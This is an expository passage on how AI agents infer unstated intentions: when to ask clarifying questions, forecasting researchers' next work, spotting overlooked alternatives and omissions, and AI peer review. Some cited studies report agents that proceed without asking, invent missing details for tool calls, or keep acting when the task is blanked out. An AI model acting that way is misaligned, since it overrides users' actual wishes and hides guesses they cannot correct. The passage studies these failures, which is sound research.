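When an agent is unsure what a request requires, it can act on its best guess without saying so, state the guess as it acts, or ask first. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, similarly sorts responses to incomplete questions by whether the agent asks for clarification, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing a problem. The last kind of response is hard to interpret because an agent that considered the alternatives and guessed can produce the same answer as one that never noticed them.

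The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong (p), how much a wrong guess would cost (L) and how much a question costs (c). If the answer would settle the matter, asking is better than acting silently when

c < p × L.

Suppose the assistant clearing the disk finds a folder of old contracts with no backup. It is 95% sure that the user no longer needs them. If it is wrong, she will spend ten hours getting new copies. A question takes three minutes of her time, including the interruption. The assistant could instead move the folder to a recycle bin and tell her. Say that she needs half a minute to read the message and has a 90% chance of noticing a mistake, which she can then undo in two minutes. These are the average costs, with all the figures invented:

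| Choice | Average cost to the user |
|---|---|
| Delete the folder silently | 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes |
| Ask first | 3 minutes |
| Move it to the recycle bin and say so | 0.5 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 600) ≈ 3.6 minutes |

Asking has the lowest expected loss here. It beats silent deletion whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%, so it would still be better if the assistant were 99% sure. Deleting the folder and stating the guess is only slightly worse than asking, because the user can restore the folder from the recycle bin. If the deletion were permanent, the message would come too late to help.

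If the folder had a backup that took ten minutes to restore, deleting it without asking would lose her only half a minute on average, and a question would waste her time. Checking for a backup first takes none of her time and may make the question unnecessary. Asking separately about forty folders would take two hours, so the assistant should show her a single list.

All this relies on a realistic estimate of p. An assistant that was wrongly 99.9% sure would calculate an average loss of 0.6 minutes and delete the contracts. Models may well make this mistake, since their confidence was a poor guide in Creanga and Dinu's classroom experiment.

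### Whether models ask

Models ask less often than they should by this arithmetic. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when told to judge whether it was ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answered such questions directly. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. The documents made the questions easier to answer, but a passage that supports one interpretation doesn't show that the user meant it.

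Agents doing longer tasks differ widely in how often they ask the user for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks that lacked some information, with a tool they could use to ask the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came 50% of the way through, by which point an agent may have based a good deal of its work on a wrong guess.

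*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested what agents do when the request is missing. Researchers took situations from the middle of earlier tasks, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and gave the agent the option of asking what it should do. GPT-5.6 Sol carried on acting in 94.6% of its responses in a simulated shop, 81.3% in a simulated household and 36.7% in simulated science experiments. A person who received "xxxx" as an instruction would probably ask what it meant. The agent had some basis for continuing because it could still see what it had done so far, although the researchers had checked these histories for text that gave away the goal.

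*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes studies that found similar problems. In one, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to invent missing details when using tools.

Telling models to ask more doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. They instead train a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the model asks when a query is ambiguous. The other depends on how much the user's reply helps, which they measure by comparing

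log p(correct answer | query, reply) with log p(correct answer | query).

A separate model that stays fixed during training supplies these probabilities. The question "Do you still need the contracts?" could earn much more than "Could you tell me more?", which would usually earn little because the reply may not contain the missing detail.

Training can produce a model that readily asks questions. The model in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions. A model that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so the study also tested whether models refrained from asking when an instruction was complete. Across both kinds of instruction, the CLEAT model correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. That figure counts all errors equally, but an unnecessary question about a file name matters far less to the user than a missing question about an irreplaceable folder.

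### When an inference overrides the request

An assistant that acts on unstated wishes may override stated ones. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that someone who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want emergency contacts to get through. But she may want no calls, even from her family, and an exception for emergency contacts would then let through calls she tried to block.

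Their AirPods scenario has a similar problem. To pass, the agent must centre the sound balance, which was set to favour the right side. The scenario gives no reason for that setting, but a user who hears poorly in one ear could have chosen it. The pass criteria don't require the agent to restore the original balance afterwards. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their scenarios reflect their own perspectives, and that expectations may vary with culture, age and technical background.

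An assistant that takes people literally still has to interpret their requests and can still override their wishes. If a user tells it to delete her old documents, it has to decide what counts as old, and if it deletes the only copy of her thesis, it has overridden her wishes. Her words are still the best evidence of what she wants. If she adds "including anything without a backup", she is much less likely to want those files kept, and the assistant has little reason to keep them.

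In the harder cases, her words allow the inference but don't confirm it, as with the calls. A wrong guess does more damage if she doesn't know about it, because she will assume that her phone is blocking everyone. The assistant can tell her, "Calls from your emergency contacts will still ring", so that she can turn the exception off if she doesn't want it.

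## Predicting what an author will do next

The clinic manager plans to start with a pilot, but her memo doesn't mention it. A model might guess this from the memo, but nobody could check the guess without asking her or following the clinic for months.

Predictions about what an author will do next are easier to check with research papers, because papers carry dates and their authors' names, and most researchers publish again. An experimenter can give a model only what was available before a cutoff date, ask it what will come next, and compare its answer with later papers.

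### Why a forecast might come true

Suppose a model predicts that the clinic will run a pilot, and the clinic then runs one. The model may have inferred the manager's plan from what she wrote. It may instead have relied on the fact that clinics usually try reminders on a small group first, in which case it would have predicted a pilot for any manager. Or it may have reproduced the result from the clinic's report on the pilot, if that report was in its training data.

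Testing a model on papers that appeared after its training helps to rule out the possibility that it is remembering them. An experimenter also has to compare forecasts for different people in the same field to distinguish an author's plan from the direction of her field. Most forecasting studies can't make this comparison because they don't forecast for individuals.

### Forecasting a whole field

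Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested forecasts for research communities. They sorted 42,760 machine-learning papers from April 2024 to September 2025 into 52 overlapping topics, such as medical imaging. Each topic had twelve monthly cutoffs, giving 624 rounds. In each round, a model received material from papers before the cutoff and forecast about the next four months of research by proposing five ideas, each with a problem and an approach.

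For each idea, a search program picked the ten later papers closest to it in meaning. GPT-4.1-mini compared the idea with each paper and scored the match from 0 to 3 on the problem, the method and how fully the paper carried out the specific idea. A paper counted as a match if its problem and method scores added up to at least 5 and its third score was at least 2. Each paper could count as a match for only one idea per round.

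The researchers compared five ways of presenting the earlier papers. Models did best when they condensed up to 60 recent papers into one paragraph and forecast from that paragraph alone. The table compares this method with forecasting directly from up to 20 recent abstracts.

| Model | Rounds with a match, from abstracts | Rounds with a match, from a summary | Ideas that matched, from a summary |
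|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 95% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62% | 95% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 53% | 17% |

Li and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to build each idea from a research direction, a gap and a type of move, such as extending a method or transferring it to a new area. It had a match in 55% of rounds, slightly fewer than the untrained model had when working from abstracts, but a conversion step may have removed useful detail from the trained model's ideas.

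Vague forecasts come true more easily than specific ones, so a 95% success rate may not show much foresight. For example, "Clinics will try to reduce missed appointments" is almost certain to come true. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rate the breadth of 832 forecasts from 0 to 12, without showing it any later papers. Forecasts from summaries averaged 3.6 for GPT-4.1 and about 6.5 for the two Qwen2.5 models. The narrowest group of forecasts matched a later paper 21% of the time, and the broadest group 41%. For all three models, forecasts from summaries were broader than forecasts from abstracts, so breadth may explain some of the improvement from using summaries.

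Li and colleagues could not tell how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from making broader forecasts, because few of its forecasts were as narrow as GPT-4.1's. Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its lead when a match required the top score for carrying out the idea. But that score measures how closely a paper fits an idea, and a paper can fit a vague idea very well. The stricter requirement also cut Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 53% to 5%, so the results depend heavily on what counts as a match. People find that hard to judge too, and eight annotators in an earlier part of the project agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

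The models may also have seen some of the later papers in training. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) reduced this risk by using a cutoff just after the release of the model that made the forecasts. Of its 103 hypotheses about AI research, 40 matched a later paper. Only one matched when Choi compared the hypotheses with papers on unrelated topics, so the judge was not accepting everything. Some of the 40 papers may have been public before their official date. Counting only those whose recorded date was their first public appearance leaves 27.

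Other models had labelled each hypothesis as new or as already covered by existing work. The "already covered" hypotheses matched later papers 57% of the time, compared with 34% for the new ones, although a gap this large could be due to chance. Such a gap would be expected if the forecasts mostly followed the field, since a busy area keeps producing similar papers.

### Training a model to anticipate later papers

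In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,823 papers published in 2024 at three major machine-learning conferences and tested them on 819 papers from 2025.

For each training paper, language models prepared an example:

1. They extracted the research question, worded so as not to give away the answer.
2. They chose up to five of the works the paper cited, favouring those that had probably inspired it.
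3. They wrote a proposal that the researchers might have drafted before starting, with a hypothesis, a method and planned experiments.
4. They wrote out reasoning that led from the cited works to the proposal, by finding gaps and borrowing ideas.

The researchers then trained smaller models to produce the reasoning and the proposal when given the question and the cited works. The training signal was therefore how well a model reproduced these reconstructions. A separate *future alignment score* measured the results:

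FAS(proposal) = max s(proposal, paper), taken over the ten most similar papers from 2025.

Here s is GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how well the proposal and the paper agree. Taking the maximum means a proposal needs to match only one paper to score well. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-14B, the model that improved most.

| Model or system | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, given only the cited works | 51.3 |
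| Untrained, given only the research question | 62.6 |
| Untrained, given both | 63.0 |
| Trained on proposals without reasoning | 65.1 |
| Trained with all the reasoning at the start | 66.1 |
| Trained with reasoning before each part of the proposal | 69.7 |
| AI-Researcher, an existing idea generator | 55.3 |
| Chain-of-Ideas, another idea generator | 60.8 |

The full training method raised the score by 6.7 points, or 10.6%. Two smaller models gained about 3 points each. The two idea generators may have scored low because their developers built them to generate open-ended ideas, not to forecast.

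Most of the score comes from the research question, and both the question and the choice of cited works come from the paper that the model is supposed to anticipate. In the clinic example, this would be like telling a model that the manager's next report asks whether reminders work for one doctor's patients, and then having it design the study. Designing the study is useful, but the model no longer has to work out what the manager will do next.

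The score also counts a match with anyone's paper, so a high score doesn't show that the model anticipated the particular researchers whose question it received. A good idea that nobody went on to pursue doesn't raise the score. Wang and colleagues also asked graduate students to compare 60 of the trained model's proposals with proposals based on published papers. Each kind won 25 times, with 10 ties. The students preferred the trained model's proposals to the untrained model's. This is some evidence that the proposals are good, but the students didn't judge whether anyone would carry them out.

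### What an author's own history adds

Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026), in *MUSES*, made forecasts for individual researchers. A system receives the papers that a researcher published before a cutoff and ranks 2.33 million earlier works by how likely the researcher's next paper is to draw on them. The pool of works is the same for every researcher. "Next paper" means the next one that lists the researcher as last author, which in many fields is the place for whoever led the project. The system is given no information about the new project.

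Researchers often cite the same works again, so the main test counts only works that the researcher had not cited before. The history-based methods in the main comparison placed at least one newly cited work in their top 100 in 30–37% of the 134,314 cases, compared with 5% for ranking works by popularity. SPECTER2, a program trained to compare scientific papers, did so in 32% of cases but found only 9% of the newly cited works on average.

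These results could still come from knowing only the researcher's field, since someone who has published on malaria will probably cite more malaria research. Pandey and colleagues tested this by replacing each researcher's history with the histories of three other people who had published on similar topics. They kept the candidate works, the cutoff and the correct answers the same. Ranking quality, which gives more credit for correct works near the top, was 6.3 to 6.9 times as high with the researcher's own history as with the substitutes.

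A similar researcher's history should have worked nearly as well if a history revealed only someone's field. The swap changed only whose papers the system read, so the difference must come from something in the researcher's own papers that the others lack. Memorization during pretraining is an unlikely explanation, because the advantage also appeared with BM25, a word-matching formula that uses no pretrained model.

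But information about an author doesn't necessarily reveal her plans. Two malaria researchers may focus on different species, countries or methods, and each one's history will suggest the work closest to her specialty. If the clinic manager's last five projects all began with a pilot, a model could predict another pilot from that habit, even if she hasn't thought of it yet.

When Pandey and colleagues also added the title of the next paper to the history, SPECTER2's success rate on newly cited works rose by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on how they identified the works that mattered. Adding the abstract raised it by another 10 to 12 points. The title is extra evidence about one particular author, like the letter in which the manager applies for a promotion. A real forecaster would not have the title, but might be able to ask the researcher for a working title.

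### How much help a model needs

A test that marks forecasts right or wrong treats a near miss like a wild guess. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, instead measure how much help a model needs to arrive at the idea in a paper it has not seen. The procedure resembles the game of Twenty Questions:

1. The model asks a multiple-choice question about the hidden idea and gives each possible answer a probability.
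2. A guide, which is another model with a summary of the paper, picks an answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability of p, the help costs −log₂ p bits.
3. The model asks further questions until it submits an idea that a judge accepts as essentially the same.

In an illustrative example, the hidden idea is ResNet, a well-known design for image-recognition networks. The model assigns "computer vision" a probability of 0.30, so learning that this is the field provides 1.74 bits of information. After two more answers, the total reaches 7.38 bits and the model proposes the correct idea.

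Without a guide, the model could choose each answer at random according to its own probabilities. It would pick the guide's three answers with probability 2^(−7.38), or about 1 in 167. Other routes might lead to the same idea, so its chance of getting there unaided is at least that high. In general, if K is the total cost of a guided run and the judge always accepts the final idea,

P(reaching the idea unaided) ≥ E[2^(−K)],

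where E is the average over guided runs. If the judge accepts the idea only some of the time, K includes an extra cost for that.

Wen and colleagues applied this to 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, each the top paper of its day on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and research. They excluded any paper that any tested model could recall from the title. To succeed, a model had to identify the paper's main contribution and how it worked. Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits, compared with 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for GLM 5.3, which anyone can download.

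A figure of 70 bits guarantees only about a 1 in 10²¹ chance that a model would hit on a particular paper. This is a poor measure of whether the model has good ideas, since a researcher would also be very unlikely to hit on that paper. The true chance may also be much higher, because better questions could reduce the number of bits needed. Choosing at random among the three best models lowered the median to 55.8 bits.

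The number of bits the model needed shows which parts of an idea are hard to guess. One paper describes SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. The model found the research area after 11.9 bits and had a reusable skill library by 32.8. At 48.2 bits it had a hub where many agents could share skills. It learned that the library arranges skills by how they relate to each other only at 62.0 bits, and the judge accepted the idea at 64.1. On the papers where Opus 5 succeeded, it needed an average of 72 bits, of which about 12 went to finding the research area and 44 to finding missing keywords. This fits the results for whole fields, where broad forecasts came true more often than narrow ones.

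Wen and colleagues gave the models no information about who wrote the papers. If they repeated the game with the authors' earlier papers in the prompt, the improvement in the models' predictions would estimate how much those papers help predict the next one. This estimate would not separate what the authors planned from what they ended up doing.

### Plans that come to nothing

A later paper shows what its authors managed to finish. In an invented example, 100 managers write memos like the clinic manager's, and 60 of them plan a pilot. Half of these planners lose their funding or change their minds, so 30 go ahead. Of the 40 managers without such a plan, 4 run a pilot because their director insists.

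Rewarding a model for predicting outcomes can teach it to misjudge intentions. Only 34 of the 100 clinics run a pilot, so a model that sees only the memo will predict outcomes best by always answering "no pilot", which is right for 66 clinics. As guesses about what the managers planned, the same answers would be wrong for 60 of them. A model that always answered "she plans a pilot" would be right about those 60 managers, but it would score only 34 out of 100 on a test based on later events.

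Researchers sometimes abandon projects or finish them after the test period ends. Li and colleagues point out that an idea that matches no paper in the collection they searched may still appear later or elsewhere. A published paper can also describe something its authors never planned, such as an unexpected result that became the main finding.

Asking authors gets closer to what they were thinking. Pandey and colleagues asked researchers which works had shaped or inspired their papers, and received answers about 2,295 papers. For 313 papers with complete reference lists, the researchers named 839 works, 89 of which the papers did not cite, so even a bibliography omits some of what influenced its author. Using the researchers' earlier papers, SPECTER2 ranked at least one of the works they named in its top 100 in 52% of 1,633 cases. The rate was 30% of 904 cases when only works they had not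 cited before counted. But the researchers answered after publication, while looking at a shortlist of up to eight of their own references, so their answers reflect what they remembered as important rather than what they had planned.

Choi's system gives its model a list of the 20 limitations that authors in a field mention most often, but combines it with so much other material that the results don't show how much the list helped. Some papers also include a "future work" section, and Wang and colleagues mention FutureGen, a 2025 system that generates one. The generated section can be compared with what the authors wrote, without waiting to see what they do. But the authors' version is an imperfect record of their plans, because they may suggest work they hope someone else will do, and leave out their most promising idea so that a competitor doesn't publish it first.

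## Finding alternatives that the author never considered

A model that guesses the clinic manager's plan for a pilot is guessing at something she had in mind. Evening appointments never crossed her mind, so she has no thought about them for a model to infer. To suggest them usefully, the model has to estimate whether they would reduce missed visits and whether this manager is likely to have overlooked them:

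P(useful suggestion) = P(relevant) × P(not considered | relevant).

The alternative must be both relevant and one the author hasn't considered. A phone call the day before is relevant, but anyone proposing text messages has probably thought of it. The manager has almost certainly not considered repainting the waiting room, but new paint won't bring patients in. Her memo gives little evidence of what she overlooked.

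### Theories that nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that whole scientific communities overlook alternatives to their theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they know of, which is safe only if they have thought of the right theory. Stanford found that past scientists often hadn't, because later scientists came up with theories that the earlier evidence supported just as well. He concluded that today's scientists have probably also overlooked such alternatives to some of their fundamental theories, and called this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

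One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin, who proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and children might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

Finnur Dellsén replied in 2017 that the danger depends on how thoroughly people have searched for rivals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a theory has a serious rival nobody knows of, and that a search would find such a rival 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that there is one falls to

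0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

But if the searchers all trained in the same methods and would find the rival 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.47. Dellsén accepted that the structure of a scientific community affects how reassuring a failed search is.

In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) give reasons to think that people searching for alternatives are often too alike. As scientists share more problems, data, methods and collaborators, they trust each other's results more, but those results become less independent. Duede and Evans cite evidence that when an eminent life scientist dies, long-time collaborators contribute less to the field and outsiders contribute more, often using different approaches. Publication records should help predict what scientists overlook if that depends on whom they work with and what they read.

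### Mapping where scientists are unlikely to look

The information scientist Don Swanson found gaps of this kind by reading. One set of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, to thick blood. Another set reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. Nobody in either field had been well placed to connect the two findings. Swanson suggested that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's, and later experiments supported him.

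Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, automated the search for such gaps. They began with a system that predicts which materials scientists will next link to a useful property:

1. The system turns each paper into a link that joins its authors to the materials and properties named in its title or abstract. A graph whose links can join more than two things is called a hypergraph.
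2. A program takes random walks through the graph. It starts at a property, picks a random paper that mentions it, picks a random author or material from that paper, and then picks another paper with that author or material. A step from one author to another imitates a conversation between collaborators, and a step between materials imitates reading.
3. The researchers remove the authors from these paths and train a small neural network on the paths as if they were sentences. Materials that tend to occur near a property end up close to it in the network's representation, and the system ranks them by closeness.

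Materials near the top of the ranking are those that scientists interested in the property could easily come across through their reading and colleagues. In one test, Sourati and Evans used papers on inorganic materials published before 2001 to pick 50 of about 100,000 compounds for each of three energy-related properties. They then checked which of these compounds scientists had linked to the property in publications by 2018. Precision, the share of predictions that were correct, averaged about twice that of an earlier method that used only the words in abstracts. When the method predicted new uses of existing drugs against 100 diseases, its precision was 43% higher than with research content alone.

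For COVID-19, 36–38% of the predicted treatments entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the method based on words. The paper describes this as an improvement of 350 to 400%, but going from 10% to 38% is an increase of 280%. The summary of an earlier version, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), gives 260%. Knowledge of who works with whom doesn't explain all the gains in these experiments. The method still clearly beat the one based on words when the random walks ignored authors, perhaps because it skipped vague words in the abstracts.

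To find ideas that scientists would miss, Sourati and Evans reversed the preference for materials within easy reach. They measured how many steps separate each material from the property in the graph, and estimated from the text of earlier papers how plausible the link was. A setting called β controls how the two measures combine. A formula that behaves as they describe is

score = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance,

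with both measures on the same scale. At β = 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour ideas close to what scientists already work on, and positive values favour distant ones. The table applies the formula to the clinic, with invented numbers for plausibility and distance.

| Idea | Plausibility | Distance | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.3 | Score at β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
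| Text-message reminders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Evening appointments | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Repainting the waiting room | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

Reminders rank first when β is 0, evening appointments when it is 0.3, and fresh paint when it is 0.8. Sourati and Evans found a similar pattern with real materials and drugs. As β rose above zero, scientists later published fewer of the proposals, and for most properties they took longer to reach the ones they did publish. When β was above 0.4, they took up none of the COVID-19 proposals during the period studied.

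Later publications can't show whether an idea that nobody pursued was any good. For about 45% of the properties, Sourati and Evans therefore scored the proposals with methods based on scientific theory. For materials that turn heat into electricity, the score was a calculated measure of electrical performance, and for drugs it was how close a compound is to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. These scores stayed high until β reached about 0.4, well above the value at which the proposals became less likely to be published. The proposals were most consistently promising when β was between 0.2 and 0.3. In the cases they examined, the proposals' average score rose above that of published discoveries as β increased, then fell.

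These scores are weaker evidence than experiments, since a compound can do well in a calculation and still be toxic or impossible to make. The absence of a publication is also weak evidence that nobody thought of an idea, because scientists often don't publish failures. Laboratories may have already tried some of the proposals and given up on them.

The system estimates what a community would miss, which is easier than estimating what one author would miss. But its graph also contains information about individuals. Of the 50 researchers the system ranked as most likely to report a new material that turns heat into electricity, 40% did so within a year. A similar calculation might identify materials that are far from one researcher's papers and collaborators in the graph. To test this, someone would have to ask the researcher which of those materials she had already considered.

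### Noticing what someone removed

A model that reviews a memo has to identify what the memo lacks. Models have sometimes done this poorly even when given the complete text for comparison. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models poems, number sequences and code changes, along with copies that had about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed. The models had to list what was missing, which a simple file-comparison program could do almost perfectly.

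The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both overlooked lines and wrongly listed ones. No model scored above 40 on the code changes. When three of the models instead had to find lines the researchers had added, they scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

The researchers' explanation is that these models process each piece of text by drawing information from other pieces, and a deleted line leaves nothing to draw on. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

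A deletion is easier to find in principle because the two versions together settle the answer:

H(missing lines | original, copy) = 0.

Any mistake therefore comes from the model. There is no fuller original of the clinic manager's memo. There are countless things she didn't write about, and nearly all of them are irrelevant. No one can mark the gaps with placeholders without first knowing what is missing.

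Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a case between these two. AI systems now draft doctors' notes from recordings of consultations, and other models check the drafts. The checking model has the transcript but no complete note to compare the draft with. The researchers, whose lead author works at a company that evaluates AI systems, made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. They had a model score each note separately, and tried eight ways of asking. The model scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and chance was 50%.

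The model did better when asked to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. With one such prompt, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. With the same prompt but no room to reason, it did barely better than chance, presumably because it couldn't carry out the steps.

A model could review the clinic memo in the same way, by listing the known ways to reduce missed appointments and checking which ones the manager discusses. This replaces the vague question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones. But a transcript contains every fact that the note should record, whereas here the model has to make the list from its own knowledge. It will suggest evening appointments only if its list includes them.

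### What human reviewers noticed and AI reviewers missed

Peer reviewers of research have to find alternatives that the author never considered. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course. In each project, two or three students fitted a model of a changing process, such as an epidemic, to data. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor combined their points with his own. Four AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the same reports and code. Their instructions ranged from no special guidance to a checklist followed by several rounds of checking.

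On average, each agent raised about a third of the points in the human reviews. The more elaborate instructions changed which problems the agents found but had no clear effect on that share. There were 271 points that none of the four agents raised, and the researchers sorted these into five themes with Claude's help.

| Theme | Missed points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 | Conclusions that did not follow from the evidence |
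| Interpretation of results | 77 | Blaming a failed calculation when the data could not settle a parameter's value |
| Presentation and figures | 60 | A time axis that ran backwards |
| Ways to improve the model | 40 | Adding stages of disease to explain several waves of an epidemic |
| Knowledge of the subject | 15 | Share prices not adjusted for stock splits |

The 40 points about improving the model come closest to alternatives the students never considered. The agents could detect that a model fitted badly but did not propose the structural change that would fix it. Most of the other points are about flaws in what the students wrote, which a reviewer can find without thinking of anything new.

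The agents may have noticed more than they reported, because the researchers limited them to 15 points each to match the length of the human lists. Four agents built on the same model also provide less evidence than four built on different models would. Nobody asked the students which alternatives they had considered. A group might have tried the extra stages, found that they didn't help and left them out of the report.

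### Recognising that an idea is new

Even if a model comes up with an unusual idea, it may describe it as more familiar than it is. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from conference papers that appeared after the tested models were trained. Reviewers had accepted the papers as new, which is good evidence that the questions were open beforehand.

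Zyskind gave six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic the same earlier papers for each question, leaving out the one that answered it, and asked in two ways whether anyone had already studied the question. In one, a researcher about to start a project asked, and the system gave an ordinary answer. In the other, the system had to judge yes or no and give a probability. The systems judged 92% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 52% of their ordinary answers. When GPT-6 Astra searched for papers itself, it judged 98% to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

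Nearly all the remaining answers hedged, for example by calling a question open while saying that earlier work had answered most of it. The systems could usually tell open questions from answered ones. On other sets of questions, some of which published papers had answered, their yes-or-no judgments were 89–99% accurate, with open and answered questions weighted equally.

Some hedging is reasonable because earlier work often answers part of a new question, but the systems overstated how much it answers. With live search, they described 43 cited papers as answering a question completely or almost completely, and a separate check found 34 of those descriptions wrong. When the systems checked the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34 themselves. AI models did the checking and labelled the answers.

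A closely related paper seems to trigger the hedging. Replacing the closest paper with one on the same general topic cut hedged answers from 61% to 33% in a test with open questions, which Zyskind had made by altering questions from published papers. More capable models did not hedge less. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but the gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers was larger (the correlation between capability and gap size was 0.81).

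Zyskind found that the gap nearly disappears if a program assembles the answer from the model's own yes-or-no judgment and its checks of the cited papers. When every system was given the same papers, plain statements that a question was open rose from 52% to 92%. But an idea already in the literature can still be new to an author, as evening appointments are to the clinic manager.

### Running the alternative

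Researchers can often check whether an alternative matters by trying it. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, did this for 20 published papers based on SEER, a large American cancer registry. An AI agent first reproduced the papers' results from the data. Other agents then worked from the 579 findings that it had reproduced in full:

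1. They identified choices behind the findings, such as which patients to include or which statistical model to use.
2. They proposed alternatives that a careful researcher might defend.
3. They reran the analysis, usually changing one choice at a time.

A model then scored each result from 1 to 9 on how much it would change the paper's conclusions. Results that scored 7 or more affected 55 findings, or 9.5%.

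One of the researchers, who has medical expertise and knows the registry, examined ten of the high-scoring cases. Nine did not seriously challenge the original paper, because in two the alternative was probably worse than the original choice and in seven it only slightly qualified the paper's conclusion. In one case, the original paper had found no significant improvement in bone cancer survival after the 1990s. An agent selected patients by tumour site instead of using the registry's category for bone cancer. This added 3,974 records and made the improvement significant, but it also changed which disease the analysis was about.

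The tenth case needs further review. The original paper attributed a rise in a rare melanoma of the head and neck mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity. An agent compared the trend in nasal tumours directly with the trend in the others and found no significant difference. The authors may have overstated the contrast, although the data are noisy.

The agents were therefore much better at producing alternatives that changed a result than at judging whether those alternatives were sound. Of the 55 findings, 41 were each found by only one of the six combinations of model and method. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that different models find different things, but false alarms would produce the same pattern. Nobody asked the original authors, so they may have already considered some of the alternatives and rejected them for good reason. The process is still useful to the authors because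 it leaves only a short list of alternatives to judge, and their effects are already known.

### Whether models share human blind spots

A model learns mostly from what people write, so how likely it is to miss what an author missed depends on how many other people share the blind spot. One clinic manager didn't consider evening appointments, but other clinics have written about them. In Swanson's case, two groups of scientists had each published half of the idea, but nobody had read both literatures. A model can be trained on both, and *Connecting the Dots* found that models can sometimes combine facts scattered across their training data.

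Other ideas may be hard for anyone to reach. In the 2021 version of their paper, Sourati and Evans distinguish biases that come from how science is organised from general limits on human thinking, such as the difficulty of searching combinations of many drugs. There are about ten trillion ways to choose four drugs from 4,000. A computer can search far more of these than a person can, but it needs a way to score them that doesn't depend on anyone having written about them.

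The peer-review comparison suggests that models and people miss partly different things. The agent without special guidance raised six or seven major points per project that the human reviewers had not. Some were errors in code that ran without warning, such as an analysis that used simulated data instead of the real data. The researchers did not verify every such point. All the agents missed the same 271 points that human reviewers raised, so asking several copies of one model may not uncover many more points.

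The objection is stronger when applied to what a model tends to suggest. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people are likely to write, and someone writing a memo about missed appointments is likely to propose something most clinics already do. This tendency would correspond to a negative β in Sourati and Evans's system. Duede and Evans describe how AI research once concentrated on systems that follow logical rules, whose early successes drew interest and money away from neural networks. A model trained on that era's papers would probably have recommended logical rules, even though some of those papers covered neural networks.

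A user can counter this tendency by asking for ideas that people in the author's position rarely have and checking each one for relevance. Sourati and Evans's results suggest asking for ideas that are only moderately unusual, since their proposals got worse once β passed about 0.4. The method works best when at least some writers have mentioned the idea. If nearly everyone who writes about a subject makes the same mistake, a model may have learned the mistake as a fact.

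## Modelling an author's mistakes

The clinic manager's £40,000 is too high because it includes slots that went to walk-in patients. To model this mistake, a reader has to work out why she made it, for example whether she forgot about the walk-ins or never knew about them. People rarely write such reasons down, because someone who notices an error usually corrects it without explaining it.

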